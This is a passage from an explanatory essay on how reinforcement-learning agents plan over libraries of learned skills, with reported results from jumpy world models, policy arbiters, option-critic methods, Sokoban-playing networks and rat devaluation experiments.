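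This selection affects which detours an agent finds. A macro for a rarely used route around the building would save little on ordinary days, so a selective system would probably discard it. If the corridor were blocked, the planner could still find that route by combining basic moves, as long as it had time for the longer search.

Korf's table avoids the utility problem because each new entry covers a separate case and adds no choices to the others. Work from 2026 also uses stored knowledge to select actions directly. A blog post that takes its title from the 1972 paper *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* credits that paper with two ideas: replacing particular objects with variables, and reasoning backward from a goal to the conditions under which an action will achieve it. The post reports that these ideas can produce learned policies that beat the best existing planning methods.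 STRIPS used its generalized plans in a search, whereas an agent that simply follows such a policy takes the actions the policy selects, without searching.

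## Planning over a library of pretrained policies

A trained policy can act without search, but a planner can also use it as a source of skills. Suppose the delivery robot has a goal-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the robot's situation and any place in the building as input and picks movements toward that place. Given the atrium as its goal, for example, the policy drives the robot there. One network therefore supplies a skill for every place it accepts as a goal. A planner can search for a good sequence of these places to use as subgoals if it can predict where the policy will take the robot when it aims for each one.

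In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother and colleagues build a planner of this kind. They don't train the frozen policies further for a new task or train a separate policy to choose among them, so the planner has to work out every sequence of policies when it needs one.

### Predicting where a policy will stop

Unlike a hallway option, which stops at a hallway, a goal-conditioned policy has no fixed stopping point, so the planner needs a rule for when to switch to the next subgoal. In Farebrother and colleagues' method, the policy continues after each step with probability β and otherwise stops, so it runs for 1/(1 − β) steps on average, or 50 steps when β is 0.98.

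The model predicts the state in which the policy will stop and skips the states on the way, which is why they call it "jumpy". If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π, the probability that it stops in state *x* is

$$m_\beta^\pi(x \mid s,a) = (1-\beta)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^k \Pr(S_{k+1}=x \mid s,a,\pi)$$

The sum adds the chance of being in *x* after one step, two steps and so on, each weighted by the chance that the policy stops at that step.

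A simulated robot with many joints has too many states for a table, so a neural network generates examples of stopping states instead. It starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the numbers until they describe a plausible state. If the robot might leave a room by either of two doors, the network generates some examples at each door, whereas simpler option models produce a misleading average of the two.

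The network can learn about a policy from recordings of an agent that follows a different one. For each recorded step, the training target is the next recorded state with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, it is the network's own prediction from that next state, using the action the policy would choose there. One network learns to make these predictions for every subgoal and for a range of values of β.

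### Scoring a sequence of policies

To compare plans, the planner has to estimate the value of following one policy for a while, then another, and so on. Two random events can end a policy's turn. The whole task ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, where γ is the usual discount. If the task continues, the agent switches from policy *k* to the next one with probability α*ₖ*. The policy therefore runs for another step with probability

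$$\beta_k = \gamma(1-\alpha_k)$$

The last policy in the sequence never switches, so its β equals γ.

The planner asks the model for a state *S*₁ where the first policy might stop, then for a state *S*₂ where the second policy might stop if it starts from *S*₁, and continues to the end of the sequence. It then combines the rewards *r* in those states:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r(S_k) \qquad\quad w_k = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_{k-1})\,e_k \qquad\quad e_k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta_k}$$

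Here *e*ₖ is the probability that policy *k*'s turn ends with the end of the task rather than a switch to another policy. The weight *w*ₖ is the probability that the task ends during policy *k*'s turn, which requires every earlier turn to end with a switch. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ), the average length of the task, turns an average reward per step into a total.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at its charger, the discount is 0.99, and the first policy has a β of 0.95, so it runs for about 20 steps. In a plan with two policies, the weights are 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second. If the plan is to aim for the atrium and then the charger, *S*₁ is never at the charger, but *S*₂ is there in, say, 60% of samples. The plan is then worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48. If going by the loading bay puts *S*₂ at the charger in only 50% of samples, that plan is worth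 40, and the planner chooses the atrium.

Farebrother and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the model is correct. Because a single sample can be far off, their planner averages 128 or 256 samples for each plan. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how to chain such models for agents that switch policies with a fixed probability. According to Farebrother and colleagues, that work used four policies in sequences of two. Their own sequences have up to 24 policies, each with its own average duration.

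### The planning loop

The planner repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a set of candidate plans, each of which is a sequence of subgoals.
2. For each candidate, it picks a first action from the first policy and estimates the value of taking that action and then following the plan.
3. It selects the candidate with the highest estimate.
4. The agent takes the first action of that plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.

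For most of the policies tested, the planner sampled 256 candidates at a time in mazes and 1,024 in tasks with cubes. It does not refine them, so it can only pick the best of each sample.

In the main experiments, the agent replans after every step, so it almost never carries out a whole plan. Farebrother and colleagues also tried following the chosen policy for five steps before replanning. This usually made little difference, but with one family of policies, success on the four-cube task fell from 39% to 0%.

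The same family also fell to 0% when the planner compared only sequences of subgoals and let the policy choose the first action. That policy chooses its actions rather randomly, and the planner had been compensating by picking the more promising ones. Some of the benefit of planning over these skills therefore came from correcting single actions, not from putting the skills in a good order.

### Choosing one policy or composing several

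A simpler way to use a library is to estimate the value of each policy on its own and act on the best. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every policy in the library if the value estimates are exact. The agent can follow different policies in different states, so it may do better than all of them.

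However, the value of each policy assumes that the agent will follow that policy from then on. In the charger example, a policy that aims for the atrium drives there and stays, so it is worth 0. A policy that aims straight for the charger might work well over short distances but get lost on long trips, reaching the charger in only 10% of samples. That policy is worth 10, so generalized policy improvement picks it. Going to the atrium first and then to the charger is worth 48, but the agent never considers this plan because it only evaluates following each policy alone.

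Farebrother and colleagues point out that generalized policy improvement and ordinary planning over single actions are both special cases of their method. If the agent switches policies after every step, the planner is choosing a sequence of single actions. If the agent chooses one action and then never switches policies again, the result is generalized policy improvement.

### Tests in mazes and with cubes

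The tests come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of tasks designed for agents that learn from recordings without rewards. In the ant mazes, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk to a given place. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one, and the longest ant-maze journeys take about 1,000 steps. In the cube tasks, a robot arm has to arrange between one and four cubes in a given pattern, sometimes by stacking them or swapping their places.

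The maze recordings show a noisy but competent walker that repeatedly heads for random places. The cube recordings show a scripted arm that picks up a random cube and puts it down elsewhere or on another cube. Both sets of recordings cover the individual movements well and may contain parts of the sequences needed in the tests.

Farebrother and colleagues trained five families of goal-conditioned policies on these recordings:

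- *Cloning* copies the actions that led to a goal in the recordings.
- *Hierarchical cloning* does this at two levels. The upper level predicts a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and the lower level copies actions that lead to it.
- *Contrastive learning* scores an action by how strongly it points to a goal, after comparing states that really followed the action with states picked at random.
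- *One-step learning* estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the agent will then behave as in the recordings.
- *TD3* estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the agent will then follow its own improved policy.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs for each policy, first alone and then with the planner.

| Task | Cloning | Hierarchical cloning | Contrastive | One-step | TD3 |
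|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 49 → 85 | 94 → 94 | 88 → 97 | 56 → 87 | 65 → 65 |
| Large maze | 18 → 73 | 78 → 92 | 84 → 90 | 21 → 61 | 23 → 48 |
| Giant maze | 0 → 3 | 42 → 79 | 16 → 29 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
| One cube | 90 → 99 | 80 → 97 | 28 → 86 | 37 → 66 | 58 → 91 |
| Two cubes | 15 → 97 | 76 → 77 | 2 → 50 | 10 → 57 | 12 → 82 |
| Three cubes | 9 → 92 | 64 → 83 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 67 | 12 → 83 |
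| Four cubes | 0 → 76 | 24 → 67 | 0 → 39 | 1 → 60 | 0 → 57 |

The cloned policies gained most from the planner. On their own they could move one cube reliably but hardly ever managed two, and with the planner they succeeded in 97% of two-cube runs. They never solved the four-cube task alone, but they solved it in 76% of runs with the planner. The policies were not retrained, so the improvement came from giving them better subgoals.

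A policy's score without planning poorly predicted how useful it would be in a plan. Hierarchical cloning was by far the best policy for two, three and four cubes without planning, but plain cloning did better on all three tasks with planning. In the giant maze, three of the policies succeeded in only 1 to 3% of runs even with the planner.

Success rates varied widely between goals, which the averages don't show. Each task has five pairs of starting states and goals. In the four-cube task, the planner with cloned policies succeeded every time on three pairs, 63% of the time on another and 17% on the last. Planning sometimes lowered the success rate. On one giant-maze goal, the contrastive policy's rate fell from 50% to 23%.

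These figures come from ten runs per goal with each of three predictive models. Farebrother and colleagues trained the models from three random starting points, called seeds, but did not do the same with the policies. The spread between seeds therefore doesn't measure how much results would vary if someone retrained the policies.

Across the policy families and the longer tasks, the average success rate was 89% higher in relative terms than with generalized policy improvement, and about three times as high as with planning over single actions (a 201% relative increase). The planner for single actions drew its candidate actions from the policy for the final goal, while the planner for cubes drew its subgoals from a much broader source. Some of the 201% increase may therefore come from better candidates as well as longer skills.

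Farebrother and colleagues also compared their planner with HIQL and SHARSA, two agents in which a trained upper level picks subgoals or skills. In the four-cube task, the planner with hierarchical cloning succeeded in 67% of runs, SHARSA in 9% and HIQL in none. In the medium maze, HIQL and the planner performed about equally well, at 96% and 94%. The size of the gain from planning is less certain than these comparisons suggest, because the paper reports the four-cube success rate of hierarchical cloning alone as 24% in one table, as above, and 34% in another. Planning therefore adds either 43 or 33 points.

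Farebrother and colleagues made long-range predictions more accurate by adding a training rule that makes the model's long jumps consistent with its shorter ones. With one policy family in the giant maze, this cut the prediction error by 28%, and fewer predicted journeys went through walls. But success rates changed surprisingly little, because most of the jumps in a plan cover about 50 to 100 steps and the model was already accurate enough at that range to rank the candidates.

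### Where the candidate plans come from

The planner can choose only among the plans it has proposed. Any state the robot could be in is a possible subgoal, and most are useless, so the planner needs a way to sample promising ones.

In the mazes, the planner draws subgoals from the model of the policy that aims for the final goal. It samples a place where that policy would be after about 50 steps, then a place where the policy would be some steps later, and so on. It then checks whether aiming for these places one after another would work better than aiming for the final goal all the way.

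As a result, the search stays close to the routes that the trained policy usually takes. Suppose the delivery robot's policy for reaching the charger nearly always takes the north corridor. Nearly all of the 256 candidates will then have their subgoals in that corridor. The atrium may be a better route, and the planner would then score a plan through it higher, but it may never draw one.

This also helps to explain the failures in the giant maze. Farebrother and colleagues note that a cloned policy has trouble reaching distant goals, which can make the subgoals it proposes worse. If the policy makes no useful progress when given a goal on the far side of the maze, its predicted stopping places will not lead there either. But poor proposals do not fully explain the failures, because the weak policies did no better with subgoals from a different source.

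That other source is a model of the recorded behaviour, which predicts where the agent might have gone next regardless of its goal. Farebrother and colleagues used it for the cubes, where many orders of moves can work. The table shows how much the choice of source mattered with hierarchical cloning.

| Task | Subgoals from the policy for the final goal | Subgoals from the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
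| Giant maze | 79% | 35% |
| Three cubes | 45% | 83% |
| Four cubes | 9% | 67% |

The policies, predictive models and scoring method were the same in both columns. In the maze, most of the candidates from broad proposals were places that didn't lead to the goal. With the cubes, proposals from the goal-seeking policy were too narrow. The people who set up the planner chose the source of proposals for each kind of task, and the wrong choice could eliminate most of the planner's successes.

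This kind of planner can still meet the working definition of search toward a goal. It has alternatives, predicts their results and compares those results by the reward for the goal. A new goal changes both the alternatives and their scores. Training limits which alternatives the planner can compare, much as the set of options did in the four-rooms grid.

The tests do not show how such a planner would cope with a blocked route, because the walls were in the same places during training and testing. The robot in the options example could remove a single entry from its model when someone locked a passage. A jumpy model has no separate entry for the passage, so its predictions for many subgoals and starting places would be wrong. To correct them, the network would need new data or some description of the obstruction in its input.

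### A library of unrelated policies

The policies in each of Farebrother and colleagues' libraries are versions of one network with different subgoals. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses six policies trained on the same recordings with different learning methods. All six always aim for the final goal, and each decision is about which of them should be in control.

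Generalized policy improvement would compare the policies' own value estimates, but these may not measure the same thing, and one of the six policies has none. Quan and colleagues tried this comparison with three methods whose estimates at least measure the same quantity. The agent kept picking the policy with the most optimistic estimates, and it did significantly worse than with a shared measure on 14 of 18 sets of recordings.

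Their *arbiter* instead runs each policy for a fixed number of steps inside a learned model. A single value function then scores the predicted states by how well they serve the goal. Quan and colleagues trained this function together with the model for ten of the 18 sets, and took it from one of the six policies for the other eight. The policy with the highest-scoring state controls the robot for the same number of steps, and then the arbiter compares all six again.

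Averaged over the 18 sets, the arbiter succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 44% for the best single policy in each set and 39% for switching at random. In one two-cube task, the arbiter succeeded in 69% of runs, compared with 36% for the best single policy. In a recorded run, the arbiter alternated between HIQL, which moved the empty gripper to the next cube, and another policy that grasped the cube and put it down. HIQL alone solved this task in only 5% of runs, so keeping only the most successful policy would have excluded it.

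Quan and colleagues tested whether the arbiter succeeded only by picking the right policy for each run. They calculated how often at least one of the six policies would have succeeded from the same start, which is the highest success rate possible without switching policies during a run. In the two-cube task this limit was 57%, so even a perfect choice of one policy per run could not have matched the arbiter's 69%. The arbiter significantly exceeded the limit on seven of the 18 sets, where switching during a run must have contributed, and fell significantly short of it on five.

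At each decision, the arbiter searches over skills by predicting what would happen over a short stretch if a single policy stayed in control. It never compares sequences of policies, so the alternation between gripping and moving comes from a series of separate decisions rather than an order worked out in advance.

The main limit on the arbiter is its library of policies rather than errors in the learned model, since replacing the model with the true simulator raised the average success rate by only 2 points. The arbiter cannot produce behaviour that none of the six policies has, and when all six failed at the same part of a task, it usually did no better than the best of them. On one set of three-cube recordings, it succeeded in 1% of runs, compared with 5% for the best policy.

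### Learning the skills and the model together

An agent can also extend its library and its model at the same time. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, which receives a list of goals in order of difficulty, such as touching particular objects in a video game, and learns an option for each. A later option can call earlier ones as well as single actions.

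Given the full current state and an option, the model predicts only which of the listed goals will be met when the option ends. It consists of many short programs written by a language model, and the agent learns from experience how much weight to give each one. The agent starts with a bias toward expecting each option to achieve its own goal and leave the others unchanged, so it needs little data. Predicting the effect of a second option requires another full state, so the agent samples one from earlier experience that matches the first prediction.

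When AgentOWL faces a new goal, it first practises inside this model. Practice there is cheap, since each step covers a whole option. The result is a policy π^wm that suggests which options to try. In the real environment, the agent mixes these suggestions with a second policy, π^real, that it trains on real experience:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi^{real}(a \mid s) + \varepsilon\,\pi^{wm}(a \mid s)$$

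At first ε is 1, and the model's suggestions alone determine what the agent does. The agent then lowers ε to 0 so that mistakes in the model cannot limit the final policy. If none of the agent's options reliably achieves the new goal, a language model picks an intermediate goal that the agent can already achieve, and the agent learns a new option for getting from there to the new goal.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games known for difficult exploration and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They counted an option as mastered once it succeeded in more than half of its latest 100 runs. AgentOWL mastered more options than three comparison agents that learned without a model. Those agents sometimes learned faster at first, but they stopped improving when goals required long sequences that they never found by chance.

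A further test measured whether the arm could combine skills in a new arrangement. It had to put a red block on a green one. Each block could start in four positions, and the agents trained on 15 of the 16 possible arrangements. AgentOWL learned one option for lifting the red block from any of its positions and another for placing it on the green block, wherever that block was. In the arrangement left out of training, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 runs, while an agent without options or a model succeeded in 73%. On the arrangements used in training, their success rates were 98% and 96%.

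In the game Private Eye, Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested an agent on three goals it had already mastered, but started it from an unfamiliar place. It achieved the goals in only 2%, 1% and 26% of runs. When they added one option for returning to the usual starting place, it achieved all three goals in every run with no further training. A policy trained before that option existed could hardly have learned to call it, so the agent presumably used the model to find the new sequence.

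In normal training, however, the model's influence disappears as ε falls to 0. A fully trained AgentOWL option is therefore a trained chooser. The model helped it discover a good sequence of skills, as background planning helps Dyna-Q, but the option doesn't need to compare sequences when it acts.

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains skills and a model together, but its agent still plans when it acts. The paper starts from the common problem that a planner drawing random movements for a four-legged robot mostly produces meaningless twitches. The model has learned from recordings of coordinated walking, so its predictions for twitches are unreliable, and the planner may choose a plan only because the model predicts its outcome wrongly.

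The solution is a network that compresses every four recorded actions into a short code and can decode it into actions that suit the robot's current state. Training pushes the codes toward a standard normal distribution, and the planner draws its candidates from the same distribution, so a random code produces something like a short stretch of ordinary walking. The model learns to predict the results of codes, and the planner, an existing algorithm, searches for a sequence of codes that ends near the goal.

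On four tasks with goals 80 steps away, average success rose from 42% to 62%. In an ant maze, with goals two maze cells away, it rose from 0.4% to 38%. The planner without skills also chose four actions at a time, so the improvement did not come from taking longer steps. The skills made the model more accurate on the candidates that the planner considers, but not on the recordings. In one of the base models, Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the part of training that shapes the distribution of codes, and the improvement disappeared.

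The planner normally draws a batch of candidates, finds the best ones, draws new candidates close to them, and repeats this several times. Couso Coddou and colleagues also tested a planner that draws one batch and takes the best candidate. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this simple planner did better with skills than the full planner did with single actions. In one task with distant goals, it also did better than the full planner with the same skills, succeeding in 94% of runs compared with 69%. The researchers suggest keeping the search closer to the trained distribution as it refines its candidates.

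## When the choice among skills is itself trained

AgentOWL uses its model to discover good sequences of skills, but its finished options select the next skill without comparing sequences. Many other agents are built without a planner from the start. Their upper level is a trained policy that takes the current situation, and usually the goal, as input and outputs the next skill or a subgoal for the lower level to pursue.

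### Learning what a skill is worth by using it

A basic trained chooser stores a value for every option in every state and picks the option with the highest value. A planner can compute these values from option models, but Sutton and colleagues also describe a way to learn them without any model. Suppose the agent runs option *o* from state *s*, collects a discounted reward of *r* on the way, and ends in state *s′* after *k* steps. It then adjusts the stored value:

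$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right)$$

Dyna-Q makes the same kind of adjustment for single actions, but mostly from its model's predictions, whereas here every adjustment comes from real experience. If the delivery robot keeps trying every option everywhere, its stored values approach those a planner would compute, and on ordinary days it takes the same route as a robot that plans.

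The trained chooser and the planner behave differently when someone locks the passage between the north door and the charger. At the north door, the chooser's stored values are 0.59 for A2, which leads through the passage, and 0.21 for Return, which leads back to the junction. If the robot cannot see the lock, it runs A2, gives up after two steps, and is still at the north door with no reward. With a discount of 0.9 and α at 0.5, each failure lowers A2's value by about 10%, so the robot tries the passage 11 times before Return has the higher value. Back at the junction, the stored value of A1 is still 0.35, and the robot sets off for the north door again. A planner can remove A2 from its model after the first failure and recompute all the values together.

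If the robot can see the lock and trained with locked passages, it may turn round as promptly as the planner.

### The goal as an input

A chooser whose values depend only on the state works for only one goal. Designers can add the goal as an input so that the same network can rank options differently for different goals. Such a network is hard to train if the only reward comes at the goal, because the agent learns little from runs that never reach it.

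*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by relabelling failed runs. If the delivery robot sets out for its charger and ends up in the loading bay, the method stores the run again with the loading bay as its goal, so the run counts as a success. In simulated robot-arm tasks without objects, relabelling raised the success rate from 0 to as much as 100%. With relabelling alone, success stayed below 11% when the arm had to move an object. Adding a second set of relabelled goals that rewarded the arm for reaching the object raised success to as much as 90%.

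A chooser with a goal input can pass the changed-goal test in the working definition. If someone moves the charger to the mail room and gives the robot the new destination, it can pick a different first skill without recomputing anything. Whether that choice is good depends on how well the network learned to use the goal during training. The policy in *EVOKE* mostly ignored the goal at first. The chooser can pass the test without comparing routes, just as a table indexed by destination can.

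### The option-critic and its collapsing skills

An agent can learn to choose among skills while it is still learning the skills themselves. The option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, made this approach popular. It uses the task's reward to train the rule for when each skill stops, so a skill becomes more likely to end where the agent estimates that choosing again would be worth more than continuing.

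Harb and colleagues found that the option-critic's options tend to shrink to single actions. One reason, according to *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), is noise in the value estimates. Suppose eight options are equally good, and random errors determine which one looks best in each state. An agent that stops its current option whenever another looks better will continue with it only one time in eight, so its options last about 1.1 steps on average. A deliberation cost, which is a penalty for switching options, discourages this, but Harutyunyan and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to the size of the penalty.

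Options can also degenerate when the chooser picks a few of them far more often than the rest. Romio and colleagues build on a later version of the option-critic that counters this by updating every relevant option after each step, not just the one that is running. If either kind of collapse goes far enough, the agent has an ordinary policy and an option structure it doesn't use, so we can't learn anything from its detours about how it combines skills.

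Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task's reward from the stopping rule altogether. Their method trains each option to end in predictable places, by reducing the entropy of its end states:

$$H(X_f \mid o) = -\sum_{x} P(x \mid o)\,\log P(x \mid o)$$

Here *P*(*x* | *o*) is the probability that option *o* ends in state *x*, averaged over the states where the agent starts it. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 for a corridor option that always ends at the same door and 1 bit for one that ends equally often at two doors.

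To make this adjustment, the method learns a model of where each option ends, much like the option models that planners use. But it uses this model only to help train the stopping rule. The agent still picks options with a learned policy, without using the model, so having an option model does not show that an agent plans. A planner could also use the model's predictions, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found that options with more predictable endings were better for planning.

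### Choosing a subgoal with HIQL and SHARSA

More recent high-level policies often output a state to reach instead of choosing an option from a fixed list. In *HIQL* (2023), the upper level takes the current state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal, which is a compressed description of a state some steps ahead. The lower level then picks actions that move toward it. Both levels are policies learned from recorded data. No part of the design lists other subgoals or predicts what would follow from them.

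SHARSA, which *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) introduces, does consider alternatives. It picks an action in three steps:

1. The upper level proposes several subgoals, each resembling a state that the recorded agents might have reached a fixed number of steps later on the way to the goal.
2. A learned value function scores each proposal for the current state and goal, and SHARSA keeps the one with the highest score.
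3. The lower level imitates the recorded actions that led from states like the current one to subgoals like the chosen one.

Sourbut would probably call SHARSA search because it weighs proposals. However, SHARSA does not meet the working definition, because it has no model that predicts what would happen after each proposal. It gives each proposal a single score that summarizes how well things went in the recordings.

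That number comes from a method called SARSA, which estimates value on the assumption that the agent will go on behaving as the recorded agents did. If the recorded robots wandered after reaching the atrium and seldom found the charger, the atrium's score will be low, even if the robot has a skill that would take it straight from there to the charger. SHARSA may still choose the atrium, since the atrium only has to score higher than the other proposals. The planner of Farebrother and colleagues instead predicts the result of aiming for the atrium and then for the charger, so it can give a high score to a good sequence that does not appear in the recordings. This difference may help explain why the planner did so much better than HIQL and SHARSA with four cubes, though the agents also differed in other ways.

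### Who put the skills in order

An agent can succeed with a new sequence of skills without having worked out the sequence itself. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) report experiments that differ in who or what sets the order. The agent has to visit coloured squares in a particular order, and touching a wrong colour ends the run. In one version it moves on a 7 × 7 grid, and in the other it controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot.

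Kobayashi and colleagues recorded expert agents on short tasks and trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, to predict each expert's next action. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity, to identify the expert's current subgoal. On the grid, which had four possible subgoals, the probe's accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle of the network. Accuracy also rose as a run continued, which makes sense because the first steps toward one colour are often also the first steps toward another.

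The next experiment tested whether the network could pursue a subgoal on demand. For each subgoal *g*, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small controller, a matrix *U*⁽ᵍ⁾ that changes the network's activity *e* at one layer while leaving the network itself as it was:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

With one of these controllers switched on, the network headed for the matching colours. The researchers then gave it a longer task, which on the grid had six subgoals instead of the three in each training task. None of the five changes between subgoals had occurred in training. The network succeeded at a high rate without retraining.

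The experimenters chose the order of the skills in this experiment. They switched the controllers on and off using labels that gave the correct subgoal at every moment. The result shows that skills learned in one set of sequences can work in another, which any planner over skills depends on. But it is not evidence of search, because the agent never had to decide which skill to use next.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, a *metacontroller*, without the labels. It learned to generate controllers that made the first network better at predicting the experts' actions, keeping one controller active and switching at almost exactly the moments when the expert changed subgoals. During this training it had access to each full recording, so it only had to recognize the order of subgoals the experts had set. The controllers it found were useful but imprecise. Activating the controller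 for a particular colour in the middle of a run raised the four-legged robot's success rate at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that the robot had never visited one after the other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

In the last experiment, a policy trained by reward chose the controllers without access to later steps, and it received a reward of 1 only if the agent completed the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning over single actions almost never received a reward to learn from, because its starting policy had roughly a one in a million chance of finishing. If each new controller led to one of the four subgoals at random, the chance of getting six in a row right would be one in 4,096. The policy over controllers learned to solve the task, while every method that Kobayashi and colleagues compared it with still had a success rate near zero after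 a million attempts. One comparison agent chose a new controller at every step. It started out with more successes than most of the others but did not improve, so keeping the same controller for several steps must have helped the policy learn as well as explore.

This time the agent chose the order itself, but it had practised it. Each environment had a single new task, and the sequence of colours stayed the same while the layout of squares and walls changed between runs. The policy was not given the sequence and could learn it only through reward. A different sequence would have required more training. The simplest explanation is that the policy gradually learned the right order from reward, which is closer to remembering a route than to working out a detour.

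### Trained networks that plan in Sokoban

A trained chooser can still search, and the best-studied example is a kind of network called DRC, which plays Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC learns from reward alone, without a planner or a model of the game. It is a recurrent network, meaning it carries its internal activity forward from one moment to the next, and it updates that activity three times before each move.

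In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside one of these networks. They trained probes to read from the network's activity the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

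A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan to see whether the behaviour followed. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to mark a first step along the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked in no more than about a third of cases on average.

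Bush and colleagues also gave the network extra time to compute by making the player stand still for five steps. With each update, the plan that the probes read matched the player's later actions more closely. Extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the same stage of training as the plans became readable. In some examples, the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. It also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a puzzle, although walls never changed during training.

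*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar plans but draws a more cautious conclusion. It distinguishes having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. In the network studied, a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Six steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%, mainly on puzzles where the network would otherwise have pushed its first box too soon.

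The player also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave the network time to compute. When they made the player wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the player usually then followed the path it would have taken anyway.

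The network could have done all of this by improving a single plan, without comparing it to others. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. The thinking time the network needed also did not match the number of positions that A\* had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in their sense.

A year later, four of the same researchers gave a more detailed account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which traces the plans to particular parts of the network, each standing for movement in one direction. Erasing what these parts had carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 58%, while doing the same to the remaining parts lowered it by 11%. The connections between the parts work as a piece of a model, because they extend a path to the square where a push in that direction would put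 the box. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet.

This account also includes the competition between plans that was missing in 2024. In a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active in the network at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. With this competition and the backtracking from walls, the network has alternatives, predictions, and a way to choose based on whether a path links a box to a target. Because paths also start from the targets, moving a target changes the plan. The network therefore at least partly meets the working definition, and the researchers go further and call it an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

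However, the network compares routes crudely. The researchers started it with two paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path because that path reached the target with the stronger signal. It normally finds short routes only because they take less time to grow. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks of this type, but they cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

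### What the architecture can settle

How a rule was produced, whether by training or some other way, doesn't determine whether it searches when it runs. A search produced Korf's table, but using the table requires no search. The Sokoban network learned its rule from reward and appears to search when it applies that rule.

An explicit planner's design shows whether it compares results. SHARSA's design also shows that it compares proposed subgoals, but not what happens inside the networks that propose and score them. HIQL's diagram shows a network that takes a state and a goal and returns a subgoal. A diagram of the Sokoban player looks much the same, with a board going in and a move coming out, and does not show that the player builds paths from both ends.

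The Sokoban results do not show that a policy trained to choose among skills also searches. The Sokoban network plans in single moves, its layout matches the squares of the board, and players do badly at the game if they do not look ahead. To find out whether a trained policy compares sequences of skills, researchers would have to repeat the Sokoban tests on it by reading out the candidate sequences, altering them, and checking whether the choice of skill changes.

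## Habits selected for a goal in people and rats

Psychologists similarly cannot tell, just by watching a rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times, whether it is still pressing to get food or pressing out of habit. To find out, they change what the lever does, or how much the rat wants the food, and see whether the rat presses less.

### Two tests of a goal-directed action

In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in what the action causes and to changes in the value of the outcome. An experimenter can test the first by starting to deliver food pellets just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone as when it presses. A rat that presses to get pellets should then press less. The experimenter can test the second by letting the rat eat its fill of the pellets before it returns to the lever, a procedure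 psychologists call *devaluation*.

Researchers usually run devaluation tests without delivering any pellets. If an unwanted pellet arrived after every press, the rat could learn from that to stop pressing, and even rats with very long training do so quickly. When no pellets arrive, the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with how little it now wants the food.

The devaluation test resembles the changed-goal question in the working definition of search. As with that question, passing the test does not show that the animal compared alternatives.

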